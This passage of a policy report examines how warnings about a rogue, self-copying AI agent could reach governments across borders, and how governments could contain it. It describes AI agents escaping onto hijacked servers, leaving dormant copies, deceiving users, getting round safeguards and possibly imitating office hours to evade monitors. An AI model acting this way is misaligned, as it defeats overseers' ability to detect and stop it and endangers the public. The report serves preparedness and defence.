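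Three of the six companies run very large cloud services, so the companies could find copies quickly by this route, but the governments would remain uninformed. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments, and it hoped to bring in other frontier companies. Neither the researcher nor the owner of the hijacked server can take part directly. The Forum reports that its first year led to real security improvements at member companies, but its brief doesn't describe them, so outsiders can't tell how fast warnings travel.

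*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes connecting researchers, companies and government through a system adapted from the way security specialists handle software flaws. Anyone who found a dangerous ability in an AI model would send the evidence to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would decide which reports deserved attention and pass them privately to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond. Findings would be published later, to give defenders as much time as possible.

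They also saw why their plan might fail. Definitions of a dangerous ability were too vague, so companies might flood the coordinator with trivial reports or hold back important ones. No US agency was clearly responsible for problems such as model autonomy or deception, so the government could receive a report about a self-copying agent and have nobody assigned to handle it. The plan was mainly for abilities that nobody had yet used, and defenders would have no time to prepare for an agent that was already copying itself. It also served American agencies, so a Kenyan official would hear of the danger only if someone in Washington decided to pass on the warning.

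Banks, hospitals and power companies exchange warnings about intruders through permanent organisations, usually called information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) suggest an ISAC or something similar for AI. They asked more than 20 specialists to rank ways of making AI more secure. Sharing information and incidents ranked second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, and sixth for value relative to effort.

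Some of the authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from the agenda. Their conflicts of interest mostly concern testing, auditing and tools for overseeing agents, so they cast less doubt on the ranking of information sharing. A ranking by about 20 people is still only a rough guide. It shows that specialists want a sharing centre, but not whether one would work.

Gekker and colleagues want to put speed and usefulness before completeness, while the Forum warns that short deadlines can produce premature and unreliable reports. Both positions are reasonable if they apply to different messages. The European code already sets out a quick first report, followed by updates and a final analysis. A sharing centre could do the same, sending the locations of the copies on the first day without trying to explain why the agent escaped.

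### A room for secret evidence

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. According to Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, the two sides had no shared set of facts and no routine for discussing them, so they made up the rules as they went. Hersman once ran the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction.

Hersman proposes an "AI Threat Fusion Center", where government analysts and company specialists with security clearances would review secret intelligence and company findings together. Companies would share suspicious usage patterns and findings about what their models can do, but not identifiable user logs. The government couldn't use this material to punish the companies, and the centre would stay separate from police work and foreign spying.

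A shared analysis could be useful in the Canadian case if an American spy agency had seen the same agent elsewhere. The company and the agency could not safely show each other their evidence in an ordinary meeting, but the analysis might let them learn within hours that both were looking at the same escape.

However, Hersman is mainly concerned with people who misuse AI, especially for biological weapons. She wants the centre to cover this first and add other subjects later. Its secrecy would also make it a poor place for the Canadian to start. Normally, only American citizens could get the clearances, so some of the company's engineers couldn't enter. Hersman would connect the centre to the British institute and the wider network, then perhaps to Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Kenya would have to wait for an unclassified version, and she doesn't suggest a link with China.

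### Finding rogue AI in public evidence

Researchers can also look for rogue AI without permission from a company or a government. The best-known effort is the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's Loss of Control Observatory, whose counts appeared earlier. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) explains its method. The researchers looked for "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its users didn't intend, and for related behaviour that might lead to it.

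Their software searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI together with words suggesting such behaviour. It kept only posts with an image or a link to a shared conversation, because these might contain a record of what the AI did. It screened out irrelevant posts and scored the rest out of nine. After merging reports of the same event, the researchers counted cases that scored five or more as incidents.

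Researchers found 698 incidents in over 183,420 transcripts between October 2025 and March 2026, or about one for every 263 transcripts. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion of the subject doesn't fully explain the increase. But the increase doesn't show that each AI system was misbehaving more often, since people were also giving agents more work. *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, from the small technology site 0dev, gives later figures of 306 incidents in July 2026 and 1,664 in total by August. These roughly match the daily rates reported in the press.

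The main attraction of public posts is speed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think they could reveal an incident within minutes, while incident databases may take weeks or months and rely heavily on news stories. The evidence varies in quality. They say nobody can fake a shared link to a chatbot conversation, but a screenshot is easy to alter. They found no catastrophic incident, only AI systems doing things such as lying to users or getting round safeguards.

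The Observatory would probably miss the agent in Canada, because it copies itself between servers and doesn't chat with people who might post screenshots. For such cases, Bollinger and colleagues suggest checking public records of internet addresses and security certificates, which can show unexpected new connections. They rate this as hard without private data and much easier with it. An agent's hours of activity may also reveal it. One was active on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, though a future agent could easily imitate office hours.

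They propose an international monitoring body to collect such clues from researchers in many countries. Charities could fund it at first so that it wouldn't depend on AI companies or any single government. It would watch for early signs and leave the response to others. Because it couldn't demand private records, it would pass suspicious cases to AI safety institutes, which have better access to companies. The body would help the Canadian researcher, who could find out whether others had seen the same agent. But it would also attract intruders seeking its information, and anything it published about its methods would help people design agents to evade them.

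Monitors also need a common way to say how serious a case is. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, set out five warning levels in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. Level 0 means normal operation, and Level 1 means warning signs that appear only in research or tests. Level 2 means isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same problem. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* puts the break-ins of summer 2026 at Level 2. If other institutions adopted the scale, an official in Nairobi could judge a warning from Canada more quickly, but would still need to find out whether Kenya was affected.

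### Scientists who already know each other

The Canadian researcher may have a friend who has met Chinese AI scientists at Track II talks. One series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has included leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In Venice that September, they asked governments to prepare together for emergencies, including by reporting incidents.

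Such contacts could carry a warning within an hour. The Chinese scientist who received it would know whether to take the sender seriously and could explain the technical details to officials. But the scientist might have no authority to get a server switched off and might be nervous about calling someone who had it. If the scientist was asleep or on holiday, nobody else would be on duty to receive the warning.

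In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) examine what experts from rival countries can discuss without giving away secrets. They worry that these discussions could teach a rival to build more dangerous systems or reveal how capable a country's systems are. Many useful subjects carry little of either risk, including how accidents might happen, which limits AI should never cross, and how to test for abilities that would help a misaligned AI escape oversight. Guest and Williams also note that companies may hesitate to send employees because they could let slip what the company has achieved.

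An actual escape is harder to discuss, since even mentioning it reveals something about the model to the other side. Track II participants would do better to agree beforehand on what a scientist should do with an urgent finding, including which office to call in each country. They could test the plan with an invented case.

The UN's scientific panel reaches more countries than any of these groups, but it would be more useful after an emergency than during one. It assesses evidence to support the UN's Global Dialogue, and Wong suggested that countries draw on its work. If the Canadian researcher sent it the server's records, then some months after the escape its experts could help the rest of the world understand what happened. Member states would need to give the panel a new task, and the staff for it, before it could pass on emergency warnings.

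### Why a researcher might keep quiet

An employee of the American company might have found the agent before the Canadian did. Most employees of AI companies sign confidentiality agreements, and anyone who breaks one can be fired and sued. Until 2024, departing OpenAI staff also risked losing their shares unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped that condition after a public outcry. That June, current and former employees of leading AI companies pointed out in a public letter that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many dangerous things an AI company might do are legal.

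California's SB 53 fills part of that gap. It protects employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a serious danger to the public. But it covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who saw the agent copying itself might have to rely on more general laws. Foreign governments aren't among the recipients it lists, so an employee who called Nairobi directly would be taking a much bigger risk.

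The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office accepts anonymous reports through an online form. An engineer in San Francisco could use the form, but European law probably would not help if the company then dismissed that engineer.

The Canadian's client has given permission to examine one server, but following the trail into the German or Kenyan machine without its owner's consent could be a crime. The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that it won't prosecute security research done in good faith, but that policy doesn't bind prosecutors in other countries or stop a company from suing. The safest course is to record the addresses, leave the other machines alone and give the evidence to someone with the authority to examine them.

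The company also has reasons to hesitate. Hersman explains that sending controlled technical findings to the wrong person can lead to fines or criminal charges, so a company's lawyers may think silence is safer. Competitors who pool information also risk appearing to collude. She suggests legal protection for companies that share in good faith, similar to what a 2015 US law gave companies that exchange warnings about cyberattacks.

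Contact with a rival government can look suspicious even when the message is harmless. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department's "China Initiative" investigated scientists with Chinese connections. Several prosecutions collapsed, but many researchers became wary of ordinary cooperation. China's rules might be a clearer obstacle for a Chinese researcher in the Canadian's position. Since 2021, they have banned people from disclosing unpublished software flaws to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. The researcher could tell the American company about a flaw in its own software, but could not tell the Canadian government.

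Researchers shouldn't have to contact foreign officials themselves. They could give the evidence to their own country's institute or cybersecurity team, which would send it abroad under its own name. The foreign government would also have more reason to believe it than if it came directly from a researcher.

### Comparing the routes

No single route works for every government in the example. The table includes both existing arrangements and proposals, and the speeds are estimates unless a rule sets a deadline.

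| Route | Speed | Reach | Credibility | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal report by the company | Usually 2 to 15 days | Home authorities, or the whole EU | Good on technical facts, weaker on the company's own mistakes | The event falls below the threshold |
| Institute network | Hours, if staff call each other | Ten members, without China | High | Nobody has the job of passing on alerts |
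| Singapore's pilot (proposed) | Not yet decided | Countries that choose to join | Probably high | It becomes a record of past incidents |
| Frontier Model Forum | Possibly hours | Six companies | High on technical facts | The warning stays inside the industry |
| Coordinator or sharing centre (proposed) | Hours, with enough staff | Mainly one country at first | High, if specialists check reports | Too many trivial reports |
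| Fusion centre (proposed) | Hours | The United States, then close allies | High, because it can use intelligence | Secrecy delays a version that others can read |
| Public-source monitoring | Minutes to weeks | Anyone | Mixed until somebody checks it | False alarms |
| Track II contacts | An hour to several days | Mainly experts, including in China | High among people who know each other | Suspicion falls on the scientists |
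| UN scientific panel | Months | All UN members | High | It reports after the emergency |

The Canadian researcher would probably do best to call the company, the Canadian institute and Canada's national computer emergency team on the same day. The emergency team can contact its counterparts in Germany, Kenya and China about the infected machines, and the institute can explain why this isn't an ordinary break-in.

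Using several routes helps because a warning can get stuck at each handover. Suppose a warning has to pass from the researcher to the company, then to Washington, then to Beijing, and finally to a Chinese agency that can act. If each handover works 80 per cent of the time, the warning gets through only about 41 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Adding a separate route of the same length would raise the chance that at least one warning arrives to about 65 per cent. Cutting the original route to two handovers instead would raise it to 64 per cent. These percentages are invented, but governments should probably shorten the existing routes as well as add new ones.

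### The links that are missing

The first thing missing is a place that accepts evidence from anyone, at any hour, and has staff who can judge it. The slow handling of OpenAI's Medicare email shows how much the staff matter. Wasil and colleagues proposed a telephone line for the United States, staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. They also wanted officials to regularly interview AI company employees, which would give a worried engineer someone familiar to call.

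The office that receives the evidence also needs permission, and preferably a duty, to send part of it abroad. Of the rules in the first table, only the EU's provide for sharing with foreign regulators, but they leave it optional. A short addition to the American state laws could let state officials give another country the addresses of infected machines on its territory without waiting for the federal government. Some federal officials might object that foreign relations are their responsibility, but a better response would be to name a federal office to send such notices within hours.

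The largest gap is China, which is outside the institute network and the Forum and didn't sign the September statement. The computer emergency teams can pass on technical details, and the planned channel between governments could carry the rest if Washington and Beijing name people to answer it. Until then, the Canadian's best way to explain the agent to someone in China may be to call a scientist's private number.

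A smaller problem with using several routes at once is that a government could mistake one case for several. Kenya might hear about the agent from the Canadian institute, an American company and a Chinese scientist, and conclude that three AI systems had escaped. The first office to receive the finding could prevent this by giving the case a number and asking everyone to include that number in their messages.

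## What governments could do once warned

Suppose the Canadian researcher's warning reaches an official in Nairobi, with the address of the Kenyan server and a fingerprint of the model's files. The official could get the server's owner to switch it off within an hour. But copies of the agent would still be running in Germany and China, and either could break into another Kenyan machine that evening.

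A warning is much less useful if nobody can respond effectively to the AI. Some planners value early warning because modest measures can still stop an AI that hasn't spread far. Others doubt that anything could stop an AI once it has spread widely, and put more weight on prevention.

### The stages of a response

The stages in plans for dealing with rogue AI mostly come from cybersecurity, where a response team detects an incident, confirms what it is, contains it, removes the cause and then recovers. The table applies these stages to Kenya.

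| Stage | What Kenya could do itself | What it would need from abroad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | Search its networks for the agent's known patterns of activity | The warning itself, and alerts from cloud companies that see the agent's traffic |
| Confirm | Compare suspicious files with the fingerprint | The developer's answer on whether the model is its own and whether anyone directed it |
| Contain | Isolate the server and block traffic from known copies | Cloud companies and network operators to cut off the copies in other countries |
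| Remove | Delete the copy and repair the flaw that let it in | Police to seize machines whose owners won't cooperate, and proof that other countries have removed their copies |
| Recover | Restore services from backups | Software repairs, and the developer's account of how the agent escaped |

A cloud company can usually suspend a customer under its terms of service, so calling the company may achieve more in the first hour than sending a formal request to its government. Police tend to act later because they need legal authority to seize a machine. A foreign government can also refuse to help, as Russia did when Estonia asked for assistance after the 2007 cyberattacks.

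Kenya shouldn't wait for a full explanation before isolating the server. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. It recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before anyone uses it. Isolating one server causes little disruption, even if the warning proves wrong. Officials would want stronger evidence before disconnecting a hospital, which would be much more disruptive.

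Containing the agent does not remove it, so if Kenya reopened its networks while a copy was still active in Germany, the agent could return. Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University writes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that an AI trying to survive might also leave dormant copies on ordinary devices, set to restart when the emergency seemed to be over. The affected governments would therefore have to agree on when to relax their precautions, and no existing AI warning arrangement covers that decision.

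### How drastic a response should be

Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much they disrupt everyone else. Class 0 measures affect at most one data centre. Class 1 measures might shut down a cloud company's machines across a region or cut off part of a network. Class 2 measures, such as switching off electricity supplies, could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. He would reserve these for a threat to human survival that officials had confirmed with very high confidence.

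The cause also affects whether the response should be automatic or decided by people. Suppose two companies' AI agents start bidding against each other for computing power and drive the price up faster than anyone can follow. An automatic circuit breaker, like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge, could stop them and let people restart them later. An AI deliberately evading control would adapt to a simple cut-off. For that case, Gruetzemacher wants people to authorise stronger measures step by step and keep each one in place until they have confirmed that the AI is gone.

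He suggests taking a drastic measure once an incident has done about as much damage as the measure would. This seems too late for an AI that is still spreading. Suppose shutting down a cloud region would cost $1 billion, and an agent has so far done $10 million of damage, a figure that doubles every day. The total would pass $1 billion on the seventh day, by which time the agent might have left the region. Officials should instead compare the cost of acting with the damage they expect if they don't act. Their forecast could be wrong, but a warning that included how fast the agent was spreading would improve it.

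Gruetzemacher built this scheme from earlier research and from practice in finance, nuclear power and military planning, and nobody has tried it on a real outbreak. He acknowledges that it leaves out detection, confirmation and cooperation between countries. He notes that without cooperation, a country could manage a widely spread AI only by violating other countries' sovereignty.

### What the other planners recommend

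In *The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning and an Outline to Get Started* (2025), Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND argued that such planning was urgent and outlined the institutions and rules it would need first, according to Gruetzemacher's summary.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, published the same year, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for an emergency response to a loss of control. AI companies' published safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a problem. Firewalls and malware detection might not be enough, and containment could fail if an AI had gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and its warning signs, that governments track computing power, and that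 developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) comes from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems. It plots 12 concrete scenarios from the research literature by how severe each would be and how hard it would be to stop, using economic damage as a rough measure of both. Because researchers don't yet know which abilities lead to a loss of control, the playbook concentrates on what people can decide now: where they use an AI system, what resources it can reach and what it has permission to do. An agent that books medical appointments, for example, doesn't need to be able to rent servers. Limiting these things could prevent or slow an escape, but an agent that had already stolen passwords would no longer depend on the permissions its owner gave it. Stix and colleagues therefore also want emergency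 plans that are broad and easy to put into effect.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, considers what governments could agree on after a crisis. It studies the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to new international rules for banks; the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017, which led countries to strengthen their cybersecurity authorities; and the Covid-19 pandemic, when the response was disjointed. It concludes that governments do best after a crisis when they can build on existing institutions, experts and monitoring.

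Governments could draft treaty texts in advance, with agreed limits on unacceptable risks, so that they can adopt them quickly. They could also give AI safety institutes formal powers to act in a crisis, under conditions set beforehand and subject to democratic control. Governments and companies could prepare ways to shut models down and maintain private contacts between diplomats and between experts. Governments would also need to plan how to explain a crisis to the public without causing panic or blaming the wrong party.

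Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the politics of AI made coordination nearly impossible without such a shock. Six months later the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, so modest steps may be possible without a catastrophe, although the summer's break-ins probably helped. Another drawback of waiting for a crisis is that if an early warning works, the public may never see any damage, and governments may feel little pressure to do more.

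### Last resorts against an AI that has spread worldwide

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), considers a much worse situation, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. Vermeer chose options that might work globally and that the United States could conceivably carry out alone at short notice, then asked what would have to be true for each to succeed.

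| Option | What it is meant to do | Side effects | Main doubts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear explosions in space | Damage the electronics an AI depends on with an electromagnetic pulse | Widespread loss of power and communications, and possibly nuclear war | Buildings shield computers, and the AI might recover faster than people |
| Shutting down the internet | Stop the AI spreading and keep its copies from coordinating | Severe disruption to banking, public safety and other essential services | The internet has too many routes, and the copies would survive |
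| Specialised AI tools | Use up the computing power the AI needs, or find and delete its copies | People could lose control of the tools as well | The tools are hypothetical, and might be too weak if people kept them under control |

Vermeer estimated that the nuclear option might take about 150 explosions to affect a tenth of the world's land strongly enough. Nobody could find out how well the electromagnetic pulse worked without setting one off. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack and retaliate. He considers the option extremely unlikely to meet all the conditions for success.

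Shutting down the internet would require control over many networks outside the United States. There are more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned, over 1,000 places where networks exchange traffic, and also satellites and private connections. A capable AI might find a way around a partial shutdown. During a shutdown, people would have to organise the removal of the AI's copies without the internet.

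Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools are more likely to work. Their users could give them whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power. But a tool independent enough to beat the rogue AI might also escape control, and stricter limits could leave it unable to compete. Gruetzemacher would rather use such tools to hunt for surviving copies after other measures have contained the AI, because containment can't wait for a contest between two AI systems.

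Combining the options might work better than relying on one, but Vermeer concludes that even a combination might fail. He therefore puts great weight on prevention and on coordinating with other countries before a crisis. His analysis particularly supports coordination, because he looked for measures the United States could take alone and found that one would require foreign networks and another would require the trust of other nuclear powers.

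His pessimism doesn't extend to smaller outbreaks. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre or isolating part of a network. Kenya and Germany would use these measures against the agent on their servers.

### Practising the response

RAND has also rehearsed a rogue AI emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. They faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents and had to work out what it meant for the United States, discuss responses and recommend one to the president.

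This kind of exercise can show whether advisers understand the problem and agree on what to do, but not whether a real official in Beijing would answer a call or get a server switched off. Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced a joint exercise to test that.

A joint exercise could be small. On a Saturday night, American officials could send their Chinese counterparts a fingerprint and the addresses of ten harmless test servers in Shanghai. The Chinese officials would find the machines, isolate them, check the files and reply. The two sides could then swap roles. The most useful result would be a record of how long each step took, since in the Medicare case 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia dealt with OpenAI's email.

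### What governments have adopted

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the government to include AI in its existing incident response plans. It gave much of the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including standards and portable equipment for response teams. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop in May 2026, describes two projects that NIST and the American AI testing centre planned to start. One would update advice on attacks against AI systems, and the other would cover misuse and malfunctions. The examples of malfunctions included invented facts and failures in critical infrastructure, but not an AI that copies itself to other computers.

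Governments have made more progress on reporting incidents than on responding to them. The table shows the status of some of the planners' main recommendations as of early December 2026.

| Recommendation | Who made it | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory incident reports | Somani and colleagues | Law in the EU and California, and in New York from January 2027; no US federal law |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Somani and colleagues | Partial protection in the EU and California |
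| Emergency contacts between rivals | Wilkinson and colleagues | The US and China have agreed to a channel but haven't said who will answer it |
| Ways to shut models down | Wilkinson and colleagues | Voluntary promises by companies that signed the Paris Call |
| Crisis powers for AI safety institutes | Wilkinson and colleagues | The institutes' international network still concentrates on testing |
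| Treaty texts ready for a crisis | Wilkinson and colleagues | Researchers have published drafts, but governments haven't agreed on one |

A reporting law mostly binds companies, whereas crisis powers would oblige governments to pay for staff and decide who can order a shutdown.

### Early warning or prevention

A response is much less likely to work once a rogue AI has spread to many countries. Suppose each affected government has a 90 per cent chance of removing every copy on its territory, governments fail independently, and each gets only one attempt before the AI can spread again. If the AI is in four countries, the chance that all four governments succeed is about 66 per cent. If it is in 20 countries, the chance falls to about 12 per cent, and one surviving copy may be enough for the AI to spread again. Better preparation could partly make up for a late warning. If it raised each government's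 chance of success to 98 per cent, the chance that all 20 succeed would be about 67 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why governments need both early warning and preparation.

Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable AI escapes when it still depends on computers that people can identify and hasn't yet made backups. A warning is most valuable during this period, but the period is easy to miss. For example, nobody noticed OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal for weeks.

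The risk of an AI spreading worldwide makes the case for prevention much stronger. Gruetzemacher would start by ensuring that people could always stop certain machines by hand. Power stations would have physical shutdown controls that no hacker could override, and robots would stop working unless people regularly renewed the robots' authorisation. He also wants secure supplies of food, medicine and electricity. A president would be more willing to disconnect a network if hospitals could manage without it for several days.

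Prevention will not always work, however. Stix and colleagues argue that even AI systems with the right aims could malfunction and cause a loss of control. Laws may not provide much protection soon, either. For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 24 American experts assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds. The experts were not very optimistic about most of the measures and grew more sceptical as the study went on. They gave their answers in early 2025, before the break-ins of 2026, so some may have changed their minds.

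Even a late warning could give a hospital time to disconnect its equipment and protect its backups. An earlier one could help with prevention. IST proposes seven signs of danger to watch for, including AI systems that deceive people or secretly pursue their own aims. If a laboratory in one country saw such behaviour in a test and warned other countries, companies there could cut off similar agents' internet access before any escaped. This would cause some inconvenience and take a few days' work, but no government would have to shut down anything abroad.
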